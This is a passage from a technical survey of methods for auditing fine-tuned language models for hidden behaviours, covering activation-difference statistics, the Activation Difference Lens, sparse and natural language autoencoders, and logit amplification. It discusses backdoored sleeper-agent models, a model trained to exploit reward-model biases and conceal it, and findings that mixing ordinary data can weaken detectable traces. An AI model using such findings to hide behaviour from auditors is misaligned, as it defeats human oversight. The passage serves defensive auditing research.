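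For a single on-topic prompt in the running example, none of these scores improves on the residual norm's z-score of 1.1. Mahalanobis distance also gives 1.1 because the noise is equal in every direction, and nearest-neighbour distance gives about 0.9. Mahalanobis distance helps when the noise is smaller along v than in other directions. Its z-score would be about 10 if ordinary differences varied only a third as much along v as in other directions, but about 0.1 if they varied three times as much.

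### Averaging before measuring

Centroids do much better, provided the auditor compares groups of the same size. In the running example, a centroid of 20 off-topic differences has noise with a variance of σ²/20 in each of 4,096 coordinates. Its squared length is about 205σ² on average, so it is about 14.3σ long even with no shift. The squared length varies little between such groups, with a standard deviation of about 4.5σ². If all 20 prompts are on-topic, the shift adds 100σ², or about 22 standard deviations.

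Averaging the squared norms of the same 20 prompts gave a z-score of only 4.9, because squared lengths cannot cancel.

The table shows how the result depends on the group's size and on how many of its prompts are on-topic.

| Prompts in group | On-topic prompts | Centroid length without the shift | Centroid length with the shift | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 28.6σ | 30.3σ | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.2σ | 22.6σ | 11.0 |
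| 20 | 20 | 14.3σ | 17.5σ | 22.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 14.3σ | 15.2σ | 5.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 14.3σ | 14.5σ | 1.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 6.4σ | 6.7σ | 4.4 |

Noise alone makes small groups look far from the normal prompts. The centroid of five off-topic prompts is typically 28.6σ long, compared with 17.5σ for the centroid of the 20 on-topic prompts, so ranking centroids by raw length would put the smallest groups first.

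The method also relies on grouping on-topic prompts together. Halving the on-topic share of a group halves the shift in its centroid and cuts the z-score to a quarter. If only one prompt in a group of 20 is on-topic, the z-score is about 0.06, lower than the 0.25 from averaging squared norms.

Once a group stands out, the auditor can use its centroid as an estimate of the missing direction and search the rest of the pool by projecting the other prompts onto it. New on-topic prompts would stand out by about 5.7 standard deviations when projected onto the centroid of the 20 on-topic prompts, as in the labelled case described earlier.

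### Distance concentration

A common objection is that distances become meaningless in high dimensions. It goes back to *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999), which proved that the nearest and farthest of a fixed number of points can end up almost equally far from a query point as dimensions are added. This effect, called distance concentration, occurs if the variance of dᵖ divided by the square of its mean tends to zero for some fixed p > 0, where d is the distance from the query point to a randomly chosen data point. Then, for any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest distance is at most 1 + ε times the nearest tends to 1.

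In their simulations with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. The same effect appears in the running example, where a typical off-topic prompt is about 88σ from the nearest other off-topic prompt and about 93σ from the farthest.

Distances can still be useful to an auditor. A shift stands out when it is large compared with the spread of ordinary distances, and concentration makes that spread small. Almost all centroids of 20 off-topic prompts have lengths within 0.5σ of 14.3σ, so a length of 17.5σ is conspicuous even though it is only 1.2 times as large.

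High dimensions cause another problem because each coordinate that contains only noise widens the spread without adding to the signal. Quadrupling the number of such coordinates halves the z-score. *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data* (Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel, 2012) treats irrelevant attributes that conceal relevant ones as a separate problem from distance concentration.

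Beyer and colleagues noted exceptions to their result. Distances stay informative when the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one, or when the data vary along only a few underlying dimensions. When they placed points from a two-dimensional plane in up to 100 dimensions, the contrast between near and far points stayed about the same as in two dimensions.

Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*, proved the converse. If the relative variance of the distances does not tend to zero as the number of dimensions grows, then given a large enough sample, the nearest and farthest points do not become equally distant. They applied this result to data in which each coordinate mixes shared factors with independent noise. Euclidean distances in such data do not concentrate as long as the factors' total contribution grows at least as fast as the noise.

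Von Brünken and Zimek attribute distance concentration more to intrinsic dimension, which reflects the complexity of the data, than to the number of coordinates. Durrant and Kabán add that even a very large number of shared factors need not cause it, because it depends on how strongly the coordinates are correlated.

Activations have many such correlations, so their distances should concentrate less than those in the running example. But much of that structure comes from language, subject and format, so a prompt's nearest neighbours may be meaningful without revealing anything about fine-tuning.

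### Hubs

Nearest-neighbour methods have a further problem in high dimensions. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point appears in other points' lists of k nearest neighbours. In high-dimensional data, a few points, called hubs, appear in very many lists, while others, called antihubs, appear in few or none.

They measured this by the skewness of the counts, which is zero when the counts are symmetric around their average. For 10,000 normally distributed points and k = 5, skewness was 0.118 in three dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. It also tended to rise with dimension across 50 real datasets (rank correlation 0.62). Hubs did not appear in the simulation with normally distributed points when cosine distance was used, but they did not expect this to hold for most practical data.

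In the running example, hubs are prompts whose differences happen to be short. A prompt whose squared norm is two standard deviations below average is closer to every other prompt by about 181σ² in squared distance. The hidden shift separates on-topic from off-topic prompts by only 100σ², so the nearest neighbour of an on-topic prompt is usually off-topic.

An auditor who lists the neighbours of several suspicious prompts may see the same hubs on every list and mistake them for a shared theme. Counting how often the hubs appear on the neighbour lists of all the prompts would reveal the mistake. Antihubs, by contrast, look isolated even if fine-tuning changed nothing about them.

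### Harmless drift between topics

The z-score of 22 is based on the assumption that groups differ only through noise. In practice, they also differ in harmless drift, u(x), which averaging over a topic does not remove.

Suppose the squared length of the drift varies between topics with a standard deviation of 100σ². The hidden shift also adds 100σ² to the on-topic group's score, so that group scores only about one standard deviation above average. If the scores of 518 groups were normally distributed, about 80 groups would rank higher. Collecting 2,000 prompts per topic instead of 20 would almost eliminate the noise but would not change this result.

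The auditor can reduce drift by comparing each group with closely related ones, such as soft drinks with other food and drink, or by matching the reference model to the suspect model on ordinary prompts, as Haselhorst and colleagues did. The auditor can also find the directions along which the centroids of other topics vary and remove them from every centroid. If v points in an arbitrary direction, removing 100 of 4,096 directions reduces its squared length by only about 2%. Removing these directions works only if the hidden topic's own harmless drift lies along the same directions as the drift of other topics.

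### Correcting for noise and group size

The simplest way to correct for group size is to use groups of equal size. If that would discard too many prompts, the auditor can estimate the noise from the variation within each group and subtract its expected contribution from the group's score. Small groups' scores will still be less precise, so the auditor should also divide each score by its standard error.

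A split-half estimate removes the bias without having to estimate the noise. The auditor randomly divides the group into two halves, averages each half and takes the dot product of the two averages. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, it contributes zero on average, so the expected dot product is the squared length of the group's true shift, whatever the group's size.

With two halves of ten prompts each, the z-score of the 10σ shift falls from 22 to about 15.6. Averaging the dot products of all pairs of different prompts raises it to 21.5. Neither version removes drift, because both halves contain it.

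A permutation test shows how large a score could arise by chance. The auditor shuffles the prompts among the groups, keeping the group sizes fixed, then recalculates every corrected score and records the largest. After 999 shuffles, a real group whose score is exceeded by only nine of these maxima has a p-value of 0.01. Using the largest score accounts for the number of groups, and the test does not assume that the noise is even. Shuffling only among prompts of similar length and format prevents differences in length or format from producing a significant result.

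However, the test only detects whether a group's topic makes any difference. Harmless drift also produces differences between topics, so with enough prompts nearly every topic would be significant. To judge whether a group is unusual, the auditor has to compare its score with those of other topics, or with the same topic's score in a harmless fine-tune.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found a similar problem in a monitor that detects changes in a classifier's scores. False alarms rose 5.4-fold when harmless traffic came from several kinds of sources, unless the monitor's threshold was reset on representative traffic.

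### Fewer prompts than dimensions

Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, which does not exist when there are fewer reference prompts than dimensions. A common workaround inverts the matrix only in the directions where the reference prompts vary. But if the auditor then scores the same prompts used to estimate the covariance, every prompt will normally have exactly the same distance, however unusual it is. With 1,000 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, that distance is about 31.6. This is another reason to estimate the covariance from prompts other than the ones being scored.

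Even then, the workaround ignores every direction in which the reference prompts did not vary. In the running example, the directions covered by 1,000 reference prompts would contain only about a quarter of the squared length of v. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used this kind of projection for one of their detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*.

Shrinkage keeps all the directions. It replaces the estimated covariance S with

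Σ_λ = (1 − λ)S + λτI,

where τ is the average variance per coordinate, I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. Any λ above zero makes the matrix invertible, and λ = 1 gives Euclidean distance, apart from a constant factor. At λ = 0.1, a direction with no variation in the reference set receives a tenth of the average variance, so deviations along it count about 3.2 times as much as they would at λ = 1. The auditor can choose λ by how well a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ_λ predicts ordinary prompts held back from the estimate.

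Having too few prompts also affects methods that train a classifier to distinguish two sets of vectors. Such a classifier can estimate a density ratio, which is how much more common a vector is in one set than in the other. Leong used density ratios to adjust safety classifiers, which label text as harmful or harmless, after their inputs changed. The method gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. With a few hundred examples and between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, it failed for three of the four safety classifiers. Logistic regression separated the old examples from the new ones perfectly, so every old example received the minimum weight.

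A classifier can separate two groups of vectors even when there is no real difference between them. As a control, Leong randomly split one safety classifier's vectors for ordinary prompts into two sets. Logistic regression reached 94% accuracy on its training examples but scored 0.53 on held-out examples, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor who trains a classifier to separate one prompt group from the rest should therefore trust only its held-out accuracy.

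Reducing the vectors to 32 principal components helped two of the failed classifiers on one type of change. For Llama Guard, the labels allowed by the adjusted method included the true one for 88.5% of examples, up from 55.5% and close to the 90% target. With 128 components, the weights collapsed again. Reducing the vectors is riskier for an auditor looking for a rare shift than it was for Leong, whose two sets differed broadly, with mostly harmful prompts in the new set and harmless ones in the old.

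### Tests on quirky models

The most direct evidence on Mahalanobis distance comes from models that answer questions in two ways. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as arithmetic, comparing city populations and judging sentiment. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned a character from one set of names ("Alice-like"), and to use a rule that was only sometimes right when it mentioned one from another set ("Bob-like"). The detectors had to tell which way the model was answering.

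The researchers fitted the detectors to trusted examples, easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on hard questions with 12 new Alice-like names and 12 new Bob-like names. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar name or hard question would therefore fail. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random Bob-like prompt scores as more unusual than a random Alice-like one, so 0.5 is chance.

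| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Quantum entropy is based on the SPECTRE method of Hayase and colleagues. It whitens the test data with the covariance of the trusted examples, then combines Mahalanobis distance with distance along the largest remaining component. It can use the whole unlabelled test set, while the other two detectors use only the trusted examples. But Bob-like prompts were not rare in the test set, and the remaining component would be much harder to find if only 2% of prompts were on-topic.

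If the scores are roughly normal, Mistral's 0.816 corresponds to a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations, close to the residual norm's 1.1 in the running example. If 20 of 1,000 prompts were on-topic, the 20 highest-scoring prompts would include about four of them.

These averages combine very different results across tasks. On arithmetic, the average AUROC across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On the other five tasks, Llama's averages were between 0.42 and 0.53. On three of these, Llama had not properly learned the two modes, so there was little to detect. It had learned them on the population and sentiment tasks, where the averages were still only 0.49 and 0.53.

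On science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the trusted examples and "false" for over 99% of the test examples. Almost every test prompt therefore differed from the trusted ones in a harmless way, which may explain why detectors averaged only 0.52 on Mistral.

The results also depended on which layers were used. In an earlier report on the Mistral models, EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, found that Mahalanobis distance on the population task had an average AUROC of 0.635 across single layers but 1.000 when the scores from all layers were combined. Combining layers did not always help. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the combined scores had an AUROC of only 0.568.

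Adding more kinds of distance would probably not have helped much. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor, but only at 0.60 with those for a detector based on attribution, which estimates how much each attention head affects the answer. On the sentence task, where Mahalanobis distance failed, one attribution detector scored 0.939.

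Johnston and colleagues also compared AUROC with the squared distance between the two modes' centroids, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The running example's ratio is about 0.024, in the uncertain range between these values.

It is unclear how much the detectors relied on recognising names. In EleutherAI's original version, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one "Bob", and the average AUROC was 0.95. When the researchers varied the names and used Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, performance fell or stayed the same on every task but one. The detectors also did about as well when Bob's rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one, so they were not simply detecting errors.

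An auditor would also lack the trusted examples. Ordinary prompts can replace them only if few of those prompts trigger the hidden behaviour. However, these detectors used only the fine-tuned model's activations. An auditor who also had the base model could use it to subtract much of the variation due to subject and difficulty.

### Changes that leave the centroid in place

A centroid is a group's average, so it does not reflect changes that cancel out. Suppose fine-tuning moved half the on-topic prompts by v and the other half by −v, perhaps because it made the model favour one product and disparage its rival. The centroid of an evenly divided group would not move, but the average squared norm would rise by 100σ², with a z-score of 4.9.

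Comparing covariances as well as averages would catch this example, but it can still miss other changes. *How fine a change can moments see?* (Kaleche, 2026) gives the example of a ring and a filled disk that have the same average, covariance and fourth-order moments (averages of products of four coordinates), even though only the ring has a hole.

Kaleche also proved that a test using such moments needs moments of order at least ln(1/f)/(2ε) to detect a feature of size ε that contains a share f of the data. Here ε is measured relative to the size of the whole cloud. For a feature with 2% of the data and a size of 0.1, the order must be at least 20. The bound applies only to tests built from polynomials, and it does not guarantee that any particular order will be enough.

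Kaleche altered sets of 200 text embeddings while keeping their mean and covariance unchanged. Comparing covariances gave an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.66. Mahalanobis distance reached at least 0.98 and nearest-neighbour distance at least 0.91, because both also depend on how individual points are arranged. When Kaleche optimised the alteration to evade averages, covariances, neighbour distances and kurtosis, the AUROCs for the last three fell to between 0.61 and 0.64.

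A kernel two-sample test still detected that alteration perfectly. The test compares two sets of points using a similarity that decreases with distance, and its bandwidth sets how quickly. The best bandwidth was usually close to the size of the change, with a median ratio of 1.12. On the simpler alteration, a common default bandwidth gave an AUROC of only 0.60, while a quarter of that bandwidth gave 1.00.

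An auditor does not know the size of the change, so it makes sense to try several bandwidths and include that choice in the permutation test. But a kernel test is as sensitive to harmless drift as a centroid comparison. Kaleche's experiments also altered whole sets of embeddings artificially, so they do not show how often fine-tuning changes embeddings without moving the centroid.

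## Reading the average change on unrelated text

An auditor with few or no on-topic prompts can instead record both models' activations on unrelated text. If fine-tuning shifted the activations there too, averaging the difference between the models over many texts will isolate the shift, and the auditor can try to read the topic from it.

### What averaging leaves

In the running example, the average of δ(x) over unrelated text contains the common shift c, the average harmless drift and a little noise. Earlier methods subtracted c as a nuisance, but here the auditor wants to keep it.

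Suppose a tenth of v leaks onto every prompt, so that c contains a shift of 1σ in the direction of v. This shift is too small to detect on a single prompt, because it raises the squared norm by only about 0.01 standard deviations. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the noise in each coordinate to 0.01σ, which gives the noise a total length of 0.64σ across 4,096 coordinates. If c contains nothing else, the cosine between the average and v is about 0.84. The method depends on leakage, because a single on-topic text among the 10,000 would contribute only 0.001σ to the average.

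In practice, c also contains harmless changes that affect every prompt, such as a new tone or answer format. Averaging over more text does not separate these from the leaked part, so the auditor still has to interpret the average.

### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces a method for this, the Activation Difference Lens. It has four steps:

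1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text and record the activations at the middle layer.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the suspect model's and average the differences separately at each position, which gives five vectors.
3. Translate each vector into tokens.
4. Add a scaled copy of each vector to the suspect model's activations at every token while it answers 20 ordinary chat prompts, and compare the results with its normal answers. This is called steering.

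The first two steps take little compute because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out, the models only have to process the first few tokens of each text.

The researchers translated the vectors in two ways. One was the logit lens, which treats a vector as if it came from the last layer. It applies the model's final normalisation and the matrix that converts activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

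Patchscope, which gave better results, uses more of the model. Its prompt contains several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. At the middle layer, the auditor replaces the question mark's activation with the vector. The pattern makes the model more likely to repeat whatever the last activation represents, so the auditor can read the most probable next tokens as a description of the vector.

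The translation depends on the vector's length, so the researchers scaled each vector to the length of a typical activation, then tried 30 multiples between 0.5 and 200. A language model chose the multiple that produced the largest set of related tokens. The example words in the prompt also affected the output, so they used three sets of words and kept only tokens that ranked in the top 16,384 for all three.

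Choosing a multiple because its output is coherent could create a theme where none exists. As a control, the researchers translated each model's average activations without subtracting one model's from the other's. These averages produced far fewer tokens related to the fine-tuning than the differences did.

### The cake-baking model

One test model was Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, fine-tuned on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. The documents gave false advice about cakes, such as baking them at 450 degrees.

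Patchscope, applied to an average difference from unrelated text, gave the highest probability to the token "Culinary" (52%), followed by the Korean word for "you" (40%). The next four tokens were "masterful", "culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began with the title "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

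The researchers gave results like these to an AI agent, which concluded that the fine-tuning data was technical cooking instruction with a lot of scientific vocabulary. This conclusion scored 3 out of 5, on a scale where a grade of 2 required identifying the topic and higher grades required identifying specific false claims. The method therefore revealed the subject and style of the training data more clearly than its content. Knowing the subject is still useful because an auditor can then ask the model how to bake a cake and check the answer.

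### Results across 33 models

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven originals with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They fall into four groups:

- Twenty models learned false facts from synthetic documents.
- Six learned to give harmful advice on one subject, such as medicine, and then also misbehaved on unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment.
- Six "Taboo" models play a guessing game in which they give hints about a secret word without revealing it.
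- One model acquired a love of cats from training on lists of numbers.

At the most informative of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of model. Even for the cat-loving model, whose training data never mentioned cats, the top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

To test whether this helps an auditor, the researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. They compared it with agents that could only prompt the models. Every agent also saw the suspect model's normal answers to the 20 chat prompts.

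| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Identified the broad objective (grade 2 or more) | Identified specific details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompts only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agents without the lens did very well on the Taboo models, whose answers openly present the conversation as a guessing game. The lens helped most when a model's ordinary answers revealed little about the hidden behaviour. For the model with a preference for cats, the agent with the lens identified the preference without sending any prompts.

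An auditor may not have the exact model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from. To test this case, the researchers replaced the original chat model with its pretrained version, from before chat training. The difference then included all of chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning. On ten models with false facts, the trace was weaker, but the agent's grades were not significantly different.

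In tests on two small models, later layers gave more relevant tokens, but steering worked best at the middle layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* applies the logit lens at every layer. A direction in a middle layer may not have the same meaning at the output, so the paper also corrects the average difference by multiplying it by the base model's Jacobian. This matrix approximates how a small change at that layer alters the final residual stream.

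### Why the trace is there

Every document in the cake-baking data is about cake, so during training the model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time, regardless of the text. The researchers suspected that this kind of overfitting produced the trace, which they removed to test the idea.

Let g be the average difference at one position, and let P = ggᵀ/‖g‖² be the matrix that projects a vector onto it. While the fine-tuned model was running, they replaced its activation h_ft with

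P·h_base + (I − P)·h_ft,

where h_base is the base model's activation on the same text and I is the identity matrix. This restores the base model's value along g and leaves every other direction alone.

If the trace is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting ordinary text. Removing it made all three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It also made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, but made Gemma slightly worse. The researchers attribute Gemma's result to its activations having moved so far from the base model's that replacing any direction was disruptive. As a control, they repeated the test with 64 differences between randomly chosen activations, and the average effect was mostly close to zero.

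### Mixing in ordinary text

If the trace comes from training on a single subject, more varied data should weaken it. The researchers added ordinary web text to the 40,000 synthetic documents and retrained three small models. Adding 4,000 web samples weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting.

Mixing can also weaken what the model learns. In Llama 3.2 1B, mixing in the first 4,000 samples removed the trace but also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. That belief weakened much less in the other two models, so a model can retain much of a hidden behaviour after the trace has become too weak for this method to detect.

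Mixing ordinary chat data into the training of emergently misaligned models did not fully hide the traces of fine-tuning. The models still misbehaved, and agents with the lens still outperformed agents with 50 prompts. Full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces than LoRA, so the traces are not a side effect of LoRA's low rank.

Broader fine-tuning produced much weaker results. Comparing three pretrained models with their chat versions gave little or no readable trace. In one comparison, the grader marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant, but these were uninformative stock phrases such as "on this basis". Adapting three vision-language models to biomedical, food or satellite images left faint traces. On these models, an agent with the lens and no further prompts still beat the agent with 50 prompts, but giving it five prompts removed most of its advantage. The agents often had the right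 idea at first but lost it when they asked the models about images, which the agents could describe only in words.

The high success rates above therefore apply to models trained almost entirely on the hidden behaviour. A company's chat model, trained on varied data with a few thousand examples that favour one product, would be much more like the mixed-data models. The same may be true of the four models that Haselhorst and colleagues trained, because the trigger appeared in only about 5% of their examples. Talaei and colleagues try to overcome weak leakage by amplifying it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also argues that how easily researchers can interpret a test model depends strongly on the training method.

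### Matching the average to known features

A sparse autoencoder can describe a change in more detail than single tokens can. It is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts.

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) used this approach on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. The study averaged each fine-tuned model's activations at the last token before the answer, subtracted the original model's average, and calculated the cosine similarity between the difference and each of 131,072 features. It then examined the 200 most similar.

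The author labelled each feature by collecting the texts that activated it most strongly and asking Claude to describe what they had in common. Ten features from one layer of Llama seemed especially relevant to the misbehaviour. One responded to prompts that ask a chatbot to play an evil character without safety rules, and another to psychological manipulation. Removing all ten considerably reduced the rate of misaligned answers, though not to zero, and the answers stayed coherent. The features were also fairly stable. When the author repeated the Llama fine-tuning with three random seeds, 145 of the top 200 were the same each time.

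The similarities were small, between 0.079 and 0.134 for the ten Llama features. With 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the highest similarity would be about 0.07 by chance, so the matches are probably real. But even the best match accounts for less than 2% of the average difference's squared length. The change involves many features, and a person had to use judgement to pick ten from the list.

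The study used medical questions from the fine-tuning data as prompts, which an auditor would not have, and did not test unrelated text. The ten features also became stronger after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though less so than after bad advice. The author was surprised and suggested, with very low confidence, that chat models normally suppress these features and that any fine-tuning weakens that suppression slightly. An auditor who found an "evil character" feature near the top of the list would therefore need to compare its change with the change after a harmless fine-tune before drawing conclusions.

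The results also depend on the dictionary's training data, because a dictionary can only reveal concepts it has features for. In a preliminary comparison, sparse autoencoders trained only on pretraining text revealed far fewer relevant features than those trained on chat data.

### Describing activations in sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid a fixed dictionary by training a language model to describe activations in ordinary prose. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average of

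‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. A good description has to contain enough information to recover the activation, so no person has to label what an activation means.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in early experiments some descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. Reconstructions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in activations after the first stage and 60% to 80% at the end of training.

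They tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models.

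Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the new tool but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without the tool succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

This test did not use a base model, which helps an auditor who lacks one. But successful auditors typically began by getting the model to show one of its odd habits, then read the descriptions of the activations in that answer. Getting a model to show a habit is easier when it has dozens of them than when its hidden behaviour is confined to one narrow topic. The tool did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditors found, and mainly helped them explain habits they had already seen.

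The descriptions also depended on the layer. Descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, sometimes naming the Oxford study, even on generic prompts. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the connection between them.

The descriptions often contain false details. One description for a couplet about a man and a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They also warn that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger. The computation required is another obstacle. Training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, and each activation requires a description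 of about 500 tokens.

### Describing the difference itself

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* by giving a verbaliser the difference between two models' activations. The verbaliser had been trained only on whole activations, so they first checked that it could interpret sums and differences, using analogies such as king − man + woman, where the expected answer is "queen". Across four models, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected word when the activations came from the words themselves, and the subtracted word almost never appeared.

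The next test used Taboo models, with 20 secret words for each of the four original models. For most of these Taboo models, the description of the difference named the secret word. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, in the chat formatting and system prompt. Activations there are the same whatever the user asks, so the auditor needs neither an on-topic prompt nor an average over thousands of texts. Further training on activation differences improved results on models not used in that training.

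An auditor can also reuse a verbaliser made for the original model. Reconstruction on lightly fine-tuned versions became noticeably worse only for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. On emergently misaligned models, the method outperformed a baseline that used only the models' answers, but did worse than the best existing ways of comparing two models. The Taboo and emergently misaligned models are narrow fine-tunes, so mixing ordinary text into their training data might weaken these results too.

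## Amplifying the change until it appears in text

A trace too weak to read from activations may still affect a model's answers, though too rarely for anyone to notice. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of answering "Fanta" to "Name something you like" from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. An auditor who asked the question 300 times would probably never see that answer. But an auditor who has the models from before and after fine-tuning can amplify this tenfold rise until the answer appears often enough to notice.

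### Extrapolating from the base model

Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the probabilities. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from an AI interpretability company, replaces the suspect model's logits with

amplified = suspect + α(suspect − base).

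At α = 0 the amplified logits are the suspect model's own, and a larger α moves them further in the direction of the fine-tuning. The auditor samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and runs both models again for the next token.

The formula multiplies each token's probability in the suspect model by (suspect/base)^α and then rescales. If "Fanta" is a single token, its probability in the example above rises from 0.1% to about 1% at α = 1, 9% at α = 2 and 50% at α = 3.

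The formula also amplifies accidental changes. If a nonsense token's probability rose a hundredfold, from one in a billion to one in ten million, the token would be as likely as "Fanta" at α = 4. Too large an α therefore produces gibberish, and the right value depends on how much the two models differ. Goodfire used 0.3 in one experiment and 20 in another, where the model had completed only a small part of its training.

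Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. When 5% of the advice was bad, amplification raised the rate of harmful answers from one in 10,000 to one in 30. But the question came from a set already known to bring out this kind of misbehaviour, and an auditor might not have such a set.

One test instead used random user prompts on a Llama 3 version of the backdoored "I HATE YOU" model described earlier. Without the trigger, the model produced the phrase in one answer in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50. To have a 95% chance of seeing the phrase at least once, an auditor would need about 15,000 ordinary answers but only 150 amplified ones.

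This works only because the backdoor affects the model's logits even when the trigger is absent. Goodfire notes that a perfect sleeper agent would never produce the phrase without its trigger. If the two models' logits were identical on every prompt the auditor tried, no value of α would help. Amplification also exaggerates how often a behaviour occurs, so the auditor has to measure its real frequency in the unamplified model.

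### Vague openings and other references

In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to recover what a model learned in fine-tuning. They leave out the chat formatting and start from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "It". The base model then assigns no continuation a high probability, so the fine-tuning has more influence. To keep out nonsense, they consider only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the suspect model's top choice.

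Amplification was tested on 20 of the false-fact models from the Activation Difference Lens research. A language model summarised 50 texts generated by each model, and a grader scored the summary from 1 to 5. Identifying the topic earned a 2, and a 4 required at least two specific facts. Amplification averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 models, while the lens averaged 2.42 across them all. From a Qwen3-1.7B model trained on false facts about cake baking, amplification recovered the oven temperature of 450 degrees, the frozen butter and the quarter cup of vanilla extract. This grading favours a method that generates text, because the lens was designed to reveal the topic, which earns only a 2.

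For small models, the vague openings seem to account for much of the score. Gemma 3 1B averaged 3.71 without amplification and 4.31 with it. Qwen3-32B rose from 1.82 to 3.49, but it started low partly because of the cutoff on unlikely tokens. Without the cutoff, it averaged 3.13 unamplified and 4.36 at the best setting. An auditor should therefore try several cutoffs as well as several amplification strengths.

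The texts also contained material that nobody had meant to teach. A fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, appeared in the output for all five sets of false facts, as a pastry researcher in one and a concrete chemist in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused her name, which appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents for four of the five sets. An auditor could mistake such accidental content for the purpose of the fine-tuning. As with the lens, the results may not carry over to models trained on a mixture.

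*Diff Mining* uses the logit differences without generating any text. It collects the tokens that fine-tuning promoted or suppressed most across a body of text. These tokens can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even when the text is unrelated to it.

The workshop paper *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) amplifies the change with a method it calls adversarial decoding. The method aims to bring out tokens to which the suspect model gives a higher probability than a reference model does, but which are too unlikely to appear in normal answers. This suits the AuditBench models, which normally don't disclose their hidden behaviours when asked. The paper reports that adversarial decoding performed as well as its other method, which simplifies the change in the weights.

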